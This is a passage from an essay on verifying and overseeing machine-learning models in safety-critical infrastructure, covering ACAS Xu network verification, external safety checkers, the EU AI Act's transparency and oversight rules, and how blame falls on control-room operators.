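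They applied the method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise a turn or report "clear of conflict". Its original lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for aircraft hardware, so researchers had trained 45 neural networks, together smaller than 3 megabytes, to replace it.

Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, so splitting every node into two cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex splits a node only when it has to, and splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. The researchers used it to prove that 42 networks would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. But one requirement took a total of about four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other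 four.

The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as 186 checks, covering four requirements for all 45 networks and six requirements that each apply to one network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled every check, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The rules allowed at most six hours for all 186 checks.

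This is strong evidence that a model does not have to be readable for engineers to verify it. But the ACAS Xu networks are small, with only five inputs each. In the same competition, the best program settled only 38 of 60 checks on image classifiers, though the checks were deliberately chosen to include hard cases. Over 60,000 checks on the same classifiers, the program ran out of time on about 5%.

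The verification programs can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once while settling more than 3,000 checks. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed if no other program finds a counterexample. To guard against this, a program can write out its proof for a simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shrink such proofs, including on ACAS Xu.

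Rounding also complicates verification. Many verification methods are based on exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so its result may differ from the verified one in cases very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and hardware used to judge counterexamples, which made the results repeatable but did not remove this mismatch. A decision tree mostly avoids the problem because it only compares inputs with thresholds, although the inputs may already contain rounding errors.

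*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on how likely an ACAS Xu network is to give an unsafe output. These bounds are useful when the network fails the strict requirement, but they depend on how often the engineer assumes each situation occurs. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules from an ACAS Xu network, but the rules refer to the values of nodes inside the network rather than to distances and speeds, so they would be of little use to a pilot.

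Readable models still have two practical advantages. An engineer who reads the first leaf of the transformer tree may think of a requirement about hot oil that nobody had written down, whereas a verification program checks only the requirements it is given. Readable models are also easier to repair. Adding one question fixed the tree and changed its output only where intended. Retraining a network to fix one case may change its output elsewhere, so the engineer has to check all the other requirements again.

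### Putting a checker around an opaque model

Another option is to leave the neural network unverified and correct its mistakes from outside. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified systems related to ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One advises turns and the other climbs and descents.

The original lookup tables give the right advice at a fixed grid of points. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables, ran them at every point, and stored the right advice for each mistake in a smaller table. During flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and checks the smaller table first. If it finds an entry for that point, it uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's.

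The networks were right at 99.65% of grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With their tables of mistakes, the two systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for a full table of ACAS X. Even a poor network would give correct results at every grid point when combined with its table of mistakes, but that table would be larger.

The researchers argue that this would satisfy several of EASA's requirements for verifying learned systems. If so, an aircraft manufacturer could meet those requirements without a readable model. But the guarantee covers only the grid points, so it doesn't show that the advice for the nearest point suits an aircraft between two points. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues say that a full-scale version would be considerably larger. Any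 error in the original table would also remain, because the table defines correct advice.

Power companies usually don't have such a table, but they can check a recommendation against a rule. For example, a neural network could decide when to transfer load, while a separate program blocked any recommendation to keep the load in place when the oil is above 105 °C. The program would need only one line of code, and an engineer could prove that it works whatever the network recommends.

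For switching plans, the checker could be a power-flow solver, which uses the laws of physics to calculate the flow on each line after a proposed change. It could reject any plan that overloaded a line, and the neural network would then generate another. The company would have to trust the solver and its data, but not the neural network, to avoid these overloads. This applies Fok and Weld's point that checking an answer may be much easier than finding it.

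A checker guarantees only the properties it checks, so a network could keep proposing expensive plans and the solver would accept them as long as they overloaded nothing. The designers also need a safe alternative for when the checker rejects every plan. Doing nothing may be safe for an hour on a quiet evening but dangerous during a cascading failure. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that plan and act with some independence, including in power grids. It lists fallback policies and programs that monitor a system while it runs as possible evidence of safety, but finds that developers still rarely combine such monitoring with formal proof.

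### Trusting a tested record

Some philosophers argue that people can reasonably trust a system without understanding it if it has a good record. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks that requiring an explanation from every medical AI system could deprive patients of more accurate systems, and that careful testing for a specific use matters more than explanation.

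Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue similarly in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. Evidence of reliability can include verification, tests of how the system responds to changed inputs, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do, because that also depends on values.

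This is a serious challenge to the argument for readable models. Operators already rely on instruments and simulators they couldn't explain, and it would be odd to reject a well-tested network for a readable model that made more mistakes. But a record of accurate predictions is weaker evidence than a record of good results from acting on them. Evidence that aspirin works comes from giving it to people and seeing what happens. The pneumonia network predicted past deaths accurately, but acting on its predictions would have been dangerous.

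Rare failures also require a very long record. If a system has a probability p of failing in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, approximately,

p = 3 / n

After n cases without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million cases without a failure. A control room that runs an assessment every five minutes would need more than 28 years to reach that number.

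Simulation is faster than proof. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on ACAS X used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all had gone well, they would show only that failures occur in fewer than about two in a million encounters like those simulated. A proof can rule out an exception that testing would almost never find, but a trial in a real control room can reveal problems with sensors, software and staff that nobody thought to include in a requirement.

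The record also has to come from the system in use. Con Edison replaced its feeder models too quickly for any one version to build up a record. The company could have tested the process that produced the models instead, but good average results would not guarantee that any particular model was sound. A company could use the bound above to check some requirements on each new linear model before putting it into service.

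### What a proof of the model leaves out

A proof can't show that the requirement is right. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. For 35 networks it could. This seemed to be a fault, but the researchers later judged it acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. An inadequate requirement is more dangerous than one that rules out acceptable behaviour, because engineers get no warning when a model meets it, as when the transformer tree passed the requirement about overloads.

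The proof also applies to the readings a model receives, which may differ from the actual state of the equipment. Suppose the oil is at 108 °C but the sensor reads 104 °C. The repaired tree can then recommend keeping the load without breaking the requirement. If engineers know that the sensor is always accurate to within 4 °C, they can lower the new threshold to 101 °C and prove that the tree responds in time. A lower threshold doesn't help if the sensor is stuck at 60 °C. The system then needs a second sensor or a check that the readings are plausible, as Boeing concluded when it made MCAS compare its two sensors.

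After the proof, a company might replace a transformer with one that tolerates only 98 °C, or discover that old insulation has lowered a safe limit. The proof for 105 °C would still be correct, but it would no longer protect the equipment. Al-Refai and colleagues note that safety standards require developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For the transformer tree, someone would have to record the equipment and limits used in each proof and repeat the check whenever these changed.

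Proving something about the wider plant requires a model of the plant as well. Christensen and colleagues cite research that did this for their simplified collision-avoidance systems by including the aircraft's motion after each piece of advice. Such a proof is only as reliable as its description of how aircraft and pilots respond. A power grid is harder to describe accurately because it has far more parts, some of which other companies control.

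Even with only two transformers, the trees' recommendations can conflict. Suppose that the transformers have the same rating, each has its own copy of the repaired tree, and a transfer moves 30 percentage points of load from one to the other. The first is at 120% load and the second at 85%, both have oil at 80 °C, and the overload is expected to last three hours. The first tree recommends a transfer, which leaves the loads at 90% and 115%. The second tree then recommends transferring the load back. This could repeat for hours, because the combined load of 205% is more than the two transformers can carry within their ratings. Both trees meet the oil requirement throughout, so an engineer would find the problem only by studying them together. Before the 2011 blackout, the owners of the protection schemes failed to study their schemes together.

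## Whether transparency makes operators accountable

If the two transformers passed load back and forth until one failed, someone would have to answer for the damage. The operator accepted each transfer, an engineer verified each tree, and a manager put both trees into service without asking anyone to study them together. They could all have read the trees, but that doesn't settle which of them was responsible.

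Advocates expect readable models to help make operators accountable. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, compares readable models with opaque ones with post-hoc explanations, and calls readable models "the preferred choice" for infrastructure under the European Union's AI Act. Wala reasons that operators and regulators can verify what readable models do, which supports trust and "legal accountability". Wala infers this from the properties of the models and doesn't examine a case in which a court, regulator or company had to assign blame.

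### What accountability takes

Someone has to be responsible for the decision, and other people have to know who it is. The transformer tree doesn't show whether the operator, the shift manager or the supplier answers for a transfer. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes a similar point about AI agents in computer security. If a colleague approves a change, others can question or sanction that colleague, who also has professional and legal duties. If an AI agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone.

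The responsible person also has to know enough to judge the system's output. A readable model helps most here because it shows the reason for each recommendation, but the operator still needs to know how often the model is wrong and what is happening to the equipment.

Understanding a model's recommendation is of little use to operators who lack the authority or time to act on what they know. An operator who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation, and can't reach the supervisor for ten minutes, may have a formal right to override the model but can't use it in an emergency. Smaller obstacles matter too. If a company demands a written justification for every override and none for an acceptance, its operators will probably accept recommendations they doubt.

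After an incident, an investigator needs a record of what the model received, what the display showed and what the operator did. A decision tree's path to its output is short and exact, but the company has to save the inputs as well. Accountability also requires consequences, such as compensation, discipline or an order to change the system. If these affect only operators, the company has little reason to improve a bad model.

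Dykstra proposes six conditions that a partial understanding of a system must meet to count as accountable. Some match the requirements above, such as assigned responsibility and evidence that others can inspect. Two others are easy to overlook in a control room. The organisation must make clear what it still doesn't know and keep its understanding up to date as the system changes. Con Edison's feeder model changed so often that its engineers would have had to update their understanding several times a day. None of the six conditions requires the model itself to be readable, though they are a conceptual proposal with examples mainly from software security.

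### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems and are divided between two parties. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A utility that buys a load-transfer tool is a deployer, and one that trains a decision tree for its own control room is both. The operator on shift is normally an employee of the deployer and therefore neither.

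Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

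This rule requires usable information, and a readable model isn't enough to meet it. A supplier who sold the transformer tree without accuracy figures would break the rule. So would one who knew the forecast of the overload's duration was unreliable during storms but left this out of the instructions. A neural network could comply if it came with good instructions and a display that operators can interpret, although its supplier might find it harder to describe the conditions in which it fails.

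Wala cites a 2023 paper by Panigutti and colleagues, who found that the Act requires neither explainable-AI techniques nor models that are transparent by design. They analysed a draft, but Articles 13 and 14 of the July 2026 text still contain no such requirement. Wala's preference for readable models may be good practical advice, because a short decision tree takes less work to document than a neural network. But Wala's comparison also lists readable models as meeting the Act's transparency requirements, and no model meets them by its form alone.

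Article 14, also in the European Commission's online text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much understanding is enough. Being able to stop the system matters less when it only gives advice, because switching it off does not relieve an overloaded transformer.

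Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what happens when a law adopts this non-legal concept, and note that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness, but the deployer decides how many screens an operator watches and how managers treat someone who overrides the system. Awareness may also have little effect. In the apartment-price experiments, a warning about a specific unusual apartment helped, but a general reminder during training might help far less and still satisfy Article 14.

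The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not require this for infrastructure, where waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. This requirement comes closer than any feature of a model's design to ensuring that someone is responsible and has the power to act.

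| What accountability needs | From a readable tree | From the AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | Nothing | Deployers must assign overseers |
| Knowledge | The reason for each output | Instructions on accuracy, limits and interpretation |
| Power and time | Perhaps a quicker check | The ability to override and stop, but no minimum time |
| A record | An exact path, if someone saves the inputs | Logs, whatever the type of model |
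| Consequences | Nothing | Penalties for organisations that break the rules |

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to start for critical infrastructure on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those for critical infrastructure.

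### Which control-room tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This is narrower than Wala's description, which is that the Act treats critical infrastructure as high-risk. Air traffic control and railways are not on the list, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) note that AI in aviation or rail products may still count as high-risk through separate product legislation.

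According to the draft, a safety component has to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by reducing risks of injury or property damage. The Commission excludes systems that only inform or support people, or make operations cheaper or more efficient. It also limits the category to systems run by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. A small utility without that status could run the same model as a large one and have none of these duties.

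The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, including a tool that predicts outages and warns the grid control centre so that the operator can switch loads in time. The Commission does not consider this tool high-risk, because its warning is one precaution among several and it doesn't act by itself. The Commission adds that wrongly predicting an outage doesn't cause one. That is true of false alarms, but a tool can also miss a danger, and an operator who has come to rely on its warnings may then do nothing.

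Other examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about "power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures", but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. A supplier could describe many products as either kind of system.

The transformer tree falls between these examples. It supports decisions about load, which suggests it is high-risk, but it only advises an operator, and a separate relay would probably protect the transformer if the advice were wrong. The Commission lists the availability of such a backup as a factor. If the tree switched the load automatically to prevent damage, it would look much more like a safety component.

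Mondaq reports that under the draft guidelines, adding a person to supervise a system doesn't remove its high-risk status. The guidelines also treat linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. A supplier therefore probably couldn't submit the tree for assessment without the opaque model that forecasts the overload.

The draft is similarly unclear about maintenance tools like the New York project's. It includes AI that detects worn parts if neglecting them could directly endanger people or equipment, but its examples exclude predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines where other safeguards exist. A European utility that ranked its manholes by risk of explosion could argue that its system is included or that it is excluded.

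Hand-written automation may fall outside the Act. The legal definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a recital excludes rules defined only by people. One of Wala's examples of a readable model is a rule that starts a pump when a reservoir falls below a set level. The Act's duties probably wouldn't apply to that rule if an engineer wrote it, but they could if an algorithm learned it from data.

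The Act supports the argument for readable models less than its advocates suggest, because the Commission's draft leaves out many tools that only advise an operator. The operator's understanding should matter most with these tools. The final version may change which tools are left out.

People can be legally responsible whether or not the Act covers the system. Zech and colleagues report that the Act classes AI for building operation as low-risk, but that facility managers still have to explain failures to tenants and regulators. Zech and colleagues accept either an interpretable model or a meaningful post-hoc explanation for this purpose, and also ask for manual overrides and clearly communicated safety limits.

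### What people affected by a failure can demand

The EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. A bank customer whose loan application is rejected because of a high-risk AI system can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. But Article 86, in the European Commission's online text, excludes critical infrastructure from this right, so a family can't use it to find out why a utility cut off their power based on a high-risk system's output.

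This may be for practical reasons. A blackout can affect millions of people, so individual explanations would take a great deal of work, and utilities might have to reveal weak points in the grid. Other laws may still entitle customers to information or compensation. But advocates who expect transparency to make infrastructure answerable to the public can't rely on Article 86, which wouldn't give people access to the model even if it applied.

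### Guidance for plants, grids, reactors and aircraft

The guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies covers *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Unlike the AI Act, it is voluntary. Under its four principles, owners should understand AI, consider whether it suits a particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. A readable model could help owners understand AI. Oversight and failsafes are closer to the separate checker that can block a neural network's dangerous recommendations.

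Companies on the North American grid have the same responsibilities whatever software they use. NERC's mandatory standards require them to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators and to act to keep their part of the grid reliable. After the 2003 blackout, the joint task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. An operator who expects punishment for cutting off part of a city will hesitate even when the model's explanation is clear.

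In 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper starts from existing nuclear safety principles and pays particular attention to how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. EASA likewise classifies AI by its role, which ranges from assisting a person to working with one to acting more independently.

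These documents differ in legal force, but none makes a readable model a general condition for using AI. They mostly start from the task and the consequences of failure. Under any of them, a utility could offer a readable model as part of its evidence, but it would still have to show who was in charge and what would happen if the model was wrong.

### Blame without control

Holding operators accountable can be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company that built it.

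One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which suggested to the operators that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made mistakes while using a display that misled them about the state of the plant.

A readable model could make this problem worse. An operator who accepts a bare "keep" from a black box can say they couldn't have known its reasons. If the display shows the path through a tree, the company can reply that the operator saw the reasons and approved them. The company would be assuming that people who can see a mistake will notice it, and the apartment-price experiments are evidence against that. The operator would then get more of the blame without having had a better chance of preventing the failure.

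In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable, since an agency can point to the person who reviews each decision. An expert interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

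Green proposes instead that institutions justify their systems before using them. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public could review these claims. Before relying on operators to catch the transformer tree's wrong recommendations, a utility would have to test in a simulator whether they do.

His evidence concerns government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, and it may apply less well to control rooms. Operators train for years, and British signallers routinely intervene in their automation. But the students who could see the Recommender's reasoning rejected no more of its bad advice than those who couldn't, so a utility shouldn't assume its own staff would do better.

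In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether transparency leads to accountability at all. One limit they discuss is that people may see how a system works without having any power to change it. Revealing its workings can then achieve very little, and it may leave people with the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. They also argue that seeing a system's parts is different from understanding how it behaves, and that systems change over time, so a single look can soon be out of date.

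In the 2011 blackout, an operator in San Diego who knew the 8,000-amp rule at San Onofre still had no authority to change it. A readable decision tree puts a power company's operators in the same position if only the supplier can edit it. They can see that two hours is too long for an old transformer, but they can only override the same bad recommendation each time it appears.

### Contesting the logic afterwards

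Advocates reasonably reply that courts and regulators do have power, and that readable logic gives them something specific to challenge. An expert witness can point to the two-hour threshold, show that four hours would have led to a different recommendation, and ask the company who approved the threshold and on what evidence. This moves attention from the operator to the people who designed the system.

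An investigator can also rerun a neural network with a longer expected duration, but the network has no single threshold that someone could have questioned before the accident. A decision tree has such a threshold, which makes it easier to argue that a careful designer would have seen the problem.

A threshold is harder to trace to a designer if an algorithm learned it. The two-hour value may have been set because it best fitted the company's old records, without any engineer deciding that it was safe. Responsibility then lies with the people who chose the records, decided how small the tree should be and approved the result. Their names don't appear in the tree, so the company needs to record who approved each version and why. The House Committee needed Boeing's emails as well as the rule to establish what the company's staff knew about MCAS.

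Regulators also need access to the model, because a company can keep even a readable one secret. Article 74 of the AI Act lets the authorities see the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found documents and tests insufficient. If the instructions for use included the model as a short decision tree, regulators could read it without going through that procedure. This advantage of readable models depends very little on operators.

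### Who answers for a wrong "keep"

Suppose at 4 p.m. the transformer is at 110% load, its oil is at 90 °C, and the overload is forecast to last another 90 minutes. The tree recommends keeping the load, and the display lists the conditions that led to this recommendation: load above 100%, oil at or below 95 °C, and overload expected to last 2 hours or less. The operator accepts. But the repair crew is late, and the overload continues into the evening. At 5.45 p.m. the oil passes 95 °C and the tree recommends a transfer. By then the evening peak has filled the neighbouring transformer, so the operator has to disconnect 4,000 homes.

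If nobody had told the operator about the delay, the operator did nothing wrong. If the forecast correctly predicts in 95 of 100 cases whether an overload will last more than two hours, following it was reasonable by Fok and Weld's standard of expected performance. The operator should still have to describe what happened, but the blame belongs with whoever was supposed to connect the repair crew's schedule to the forecast, or with the manager who put the tool into service without that connection.

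The answer changes if the operator had taken a call about the delay at 3.50 p.m. The display showed exactly where the call mattered, and the neighbouring transformer still had spare capacity. If the operator also had the authority to transfer the load and ten quiet minutes to think, it is fair to hold the operator partly responsible, and fairer than if the model had displayed only "keep". But if alarms were arriving every few seconds, the company should have known that nobody could be expected to connect a phone call with the third line of a decision tree.

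The designers bear some responsibility in both cases. None of the tree's three questions covers whether the neighbouring transformer will still have room later, so the tree can recommend waiting until a transfer is no longer possible. Anyone reading the questions could have noticed this omission, but the designers had months to do so and the operator had minutes. If the tree came from a supplier, responsibility also depends on the instructions. A warning that the tree doesn't account for conditions on neighbouring equipment would strengthen the supplier's defence and weaken that of a utility that ignored it.

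Investigators who started from the log could easily miss all this. The log would record that the operator had accepted a recommendation with its assumptions on the screen, and the entry would be the same whether or not the operator had received the call. The investigators would have to find out what the operator knew at 4 p.m. and who could have changed the tree before then.

The company could make their work easier by assigning each part of the tree to someone in advance. The maintenance manager could answer for the oil sensor, the planning department for the forecast, and a named engineer for each threshold and for what the tree leaves out. For a tree with three questions, this might take an afternoon. A company could assign responsibility for a neural network's inputs and approval in the same way, but it couldn't divide up the network's reasoning, because no individual weight corresponds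 to a decision that an engineer could defend.
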